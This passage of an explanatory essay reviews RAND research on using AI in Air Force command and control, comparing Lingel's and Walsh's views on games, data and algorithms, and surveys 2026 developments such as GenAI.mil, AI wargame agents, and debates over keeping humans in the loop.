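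She also warned against assuming that AI's success in games would carry over to command. Real commanders have incomplete information and poor data, and face an opponent trying to mislead them. Lingel thought other uses would be easier, such as predicting the status of aircraft in a region. This is plausible because the question changes little from day to day and staff soon find out whether the prediction was right. She considered it realistic to improve existing planning with automation and some AI.

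The 2021 paper differs in emphasis from the 2020 report. In 2020, the team said that newer games, with hidden information and continuous play, increasingly resembled command and control, and suggested training algorithms much as researchers trained them for the strategy game StarCraft. It also found a focus on existing processes too limiting. In 2021, Lingel stressed the gap between games and war and saw improving existing processes as a worthwhile goal. She may have changed her mind, or the team's report may never have matched her view exactly. The two positions are compatible if the Air Force improves its current planning while designing something different.

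A drawback of putting data first is that it is hard to know which data to organise before deciding what to use it for. Ten kinds of data, including weather, airspace and rules of engagement, appear in all three of the 2020 scenarios, so they would be a reasonable place to start.

In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, another RAND team (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) explained in more detail why games are a poor guide. The Air Force Research Laboratory had requested the study in 2019. Walsh and Eric Hastings also co-wrote the 2020 JADC2 report. The team listed the features that make a problem hard and the abilities an AI system might have, then asked an expert panel which abilities each feature called for. The team could then score how well a system suited a task. It tried the method on planning air attacks, managing sensors and rescuing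 personnel.

Walsh and colleagues concluded that game-playing programs do well because they exploit regularity. A chess program can practise millions of times under rules that never change, but in war the weather and the enemy keep disrupting the patterns. The researchers recommended using realistic test environments, combining several methods in one system, and measuring robustness and explainability as well as the quality of the answers.

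Their argument gives priority to choosing a suitable algorithm, whereas Lingel put the data first. Even well-organised data would not fix an algorithm that relies on the enemy behaving as before, so the Air Force would need both good data and a suitable algorithm. The Walsh method has the advantage of showing when a particular system is the wrong choice, but its scores rest on expert judgement and cannot replace a test of the software itself.

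RAND researchers had written about deception before either work appeared. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that technologies of misdirection were gaining on those meant to give commanders a complete view. In the full commentary on War on the Rocks, they expected most sensor data to be irrelevant, noisy or deliberately false, and signs of real targets to be rare. Geist later worked on both the Walsh study and the unpublished companion to the JADC2 report.

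### What has changed since 2021

The technology has advanced well beyond what these works describe. In 2020 Lingel and colleagues found that no AI tool had moved from research into the AOC, and they considered long two-way conversations with software a much harder problem than drafting messages. By 2026 the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service had reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols's *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force announced plans for an "AI-first force" (*DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*).

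Software can also produce plans faster than anyone can read them. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a battle-management experiment in which two AI systems gave more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour. An officer could not compare the roughly 300 solutions to each problem one by one. The figure shows that speed is no longer the main obstacle, but it does not measure how many of the solutions would have worked.

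RAND's later research supports Lingel's concern about data. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) studied how the Air Force combines intelligence from different sources to find and track targets. Mary Lee and Li Ang Zhang worked on both this report and the 2020 one. The 2025 team still wanted carefully prepared data, and said analysts should also learn where an AI system is likely to fail. It found that older systems based on expert rules remained useful and that staff were tired of learning new tools.

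The same researchers warned that analysts could lose skills as AI takes over their work. This is a problem for any proposal to keep people on the loop, because an officer who no longer makes plans may not notice a bad one. Training could help, but it would take up some of the time that automation saves.

The enemy's behaviour remains hard to model too. The Air Force wants AI agents, programs that act on their own, to represent every participant in a wargame. But the official Eliahu Niewood acknowledged in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) that the service does not really know how to include the fog of war, even for its own side. He hoped that AI versions of commanders might help. Better simulations could reduce the shortage of training data if their simulated opponents behave like real ones.

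The vulnerable headquarters described in the 2020 report are still a concern, and faster software would not protect them. Longstreet (2026) argued in *The Tactical C2 Imperative* that the Air Force still relied on fixed ground sites that would not survive within range of a major opponent's weapons.

How much control people should give up to AI is now a practical question. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported that getting airmen comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, described people starting in the loop and eventually ending up outside it. His company would benefit from that change, but it is difficult for people to approve each response when drones leave them only seconds to act.

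Lingel does not appear to have published anything on AI since the Dubai paper, and her October 2023 panel was closed to the public. The 2020 report and RAND's summary of the 2021 paper discuss whether AI would be useful and reliable in military planning, but not wider dangers such as humans losing control of advanced AI. Lingel's views on those dangers are not publicly known.
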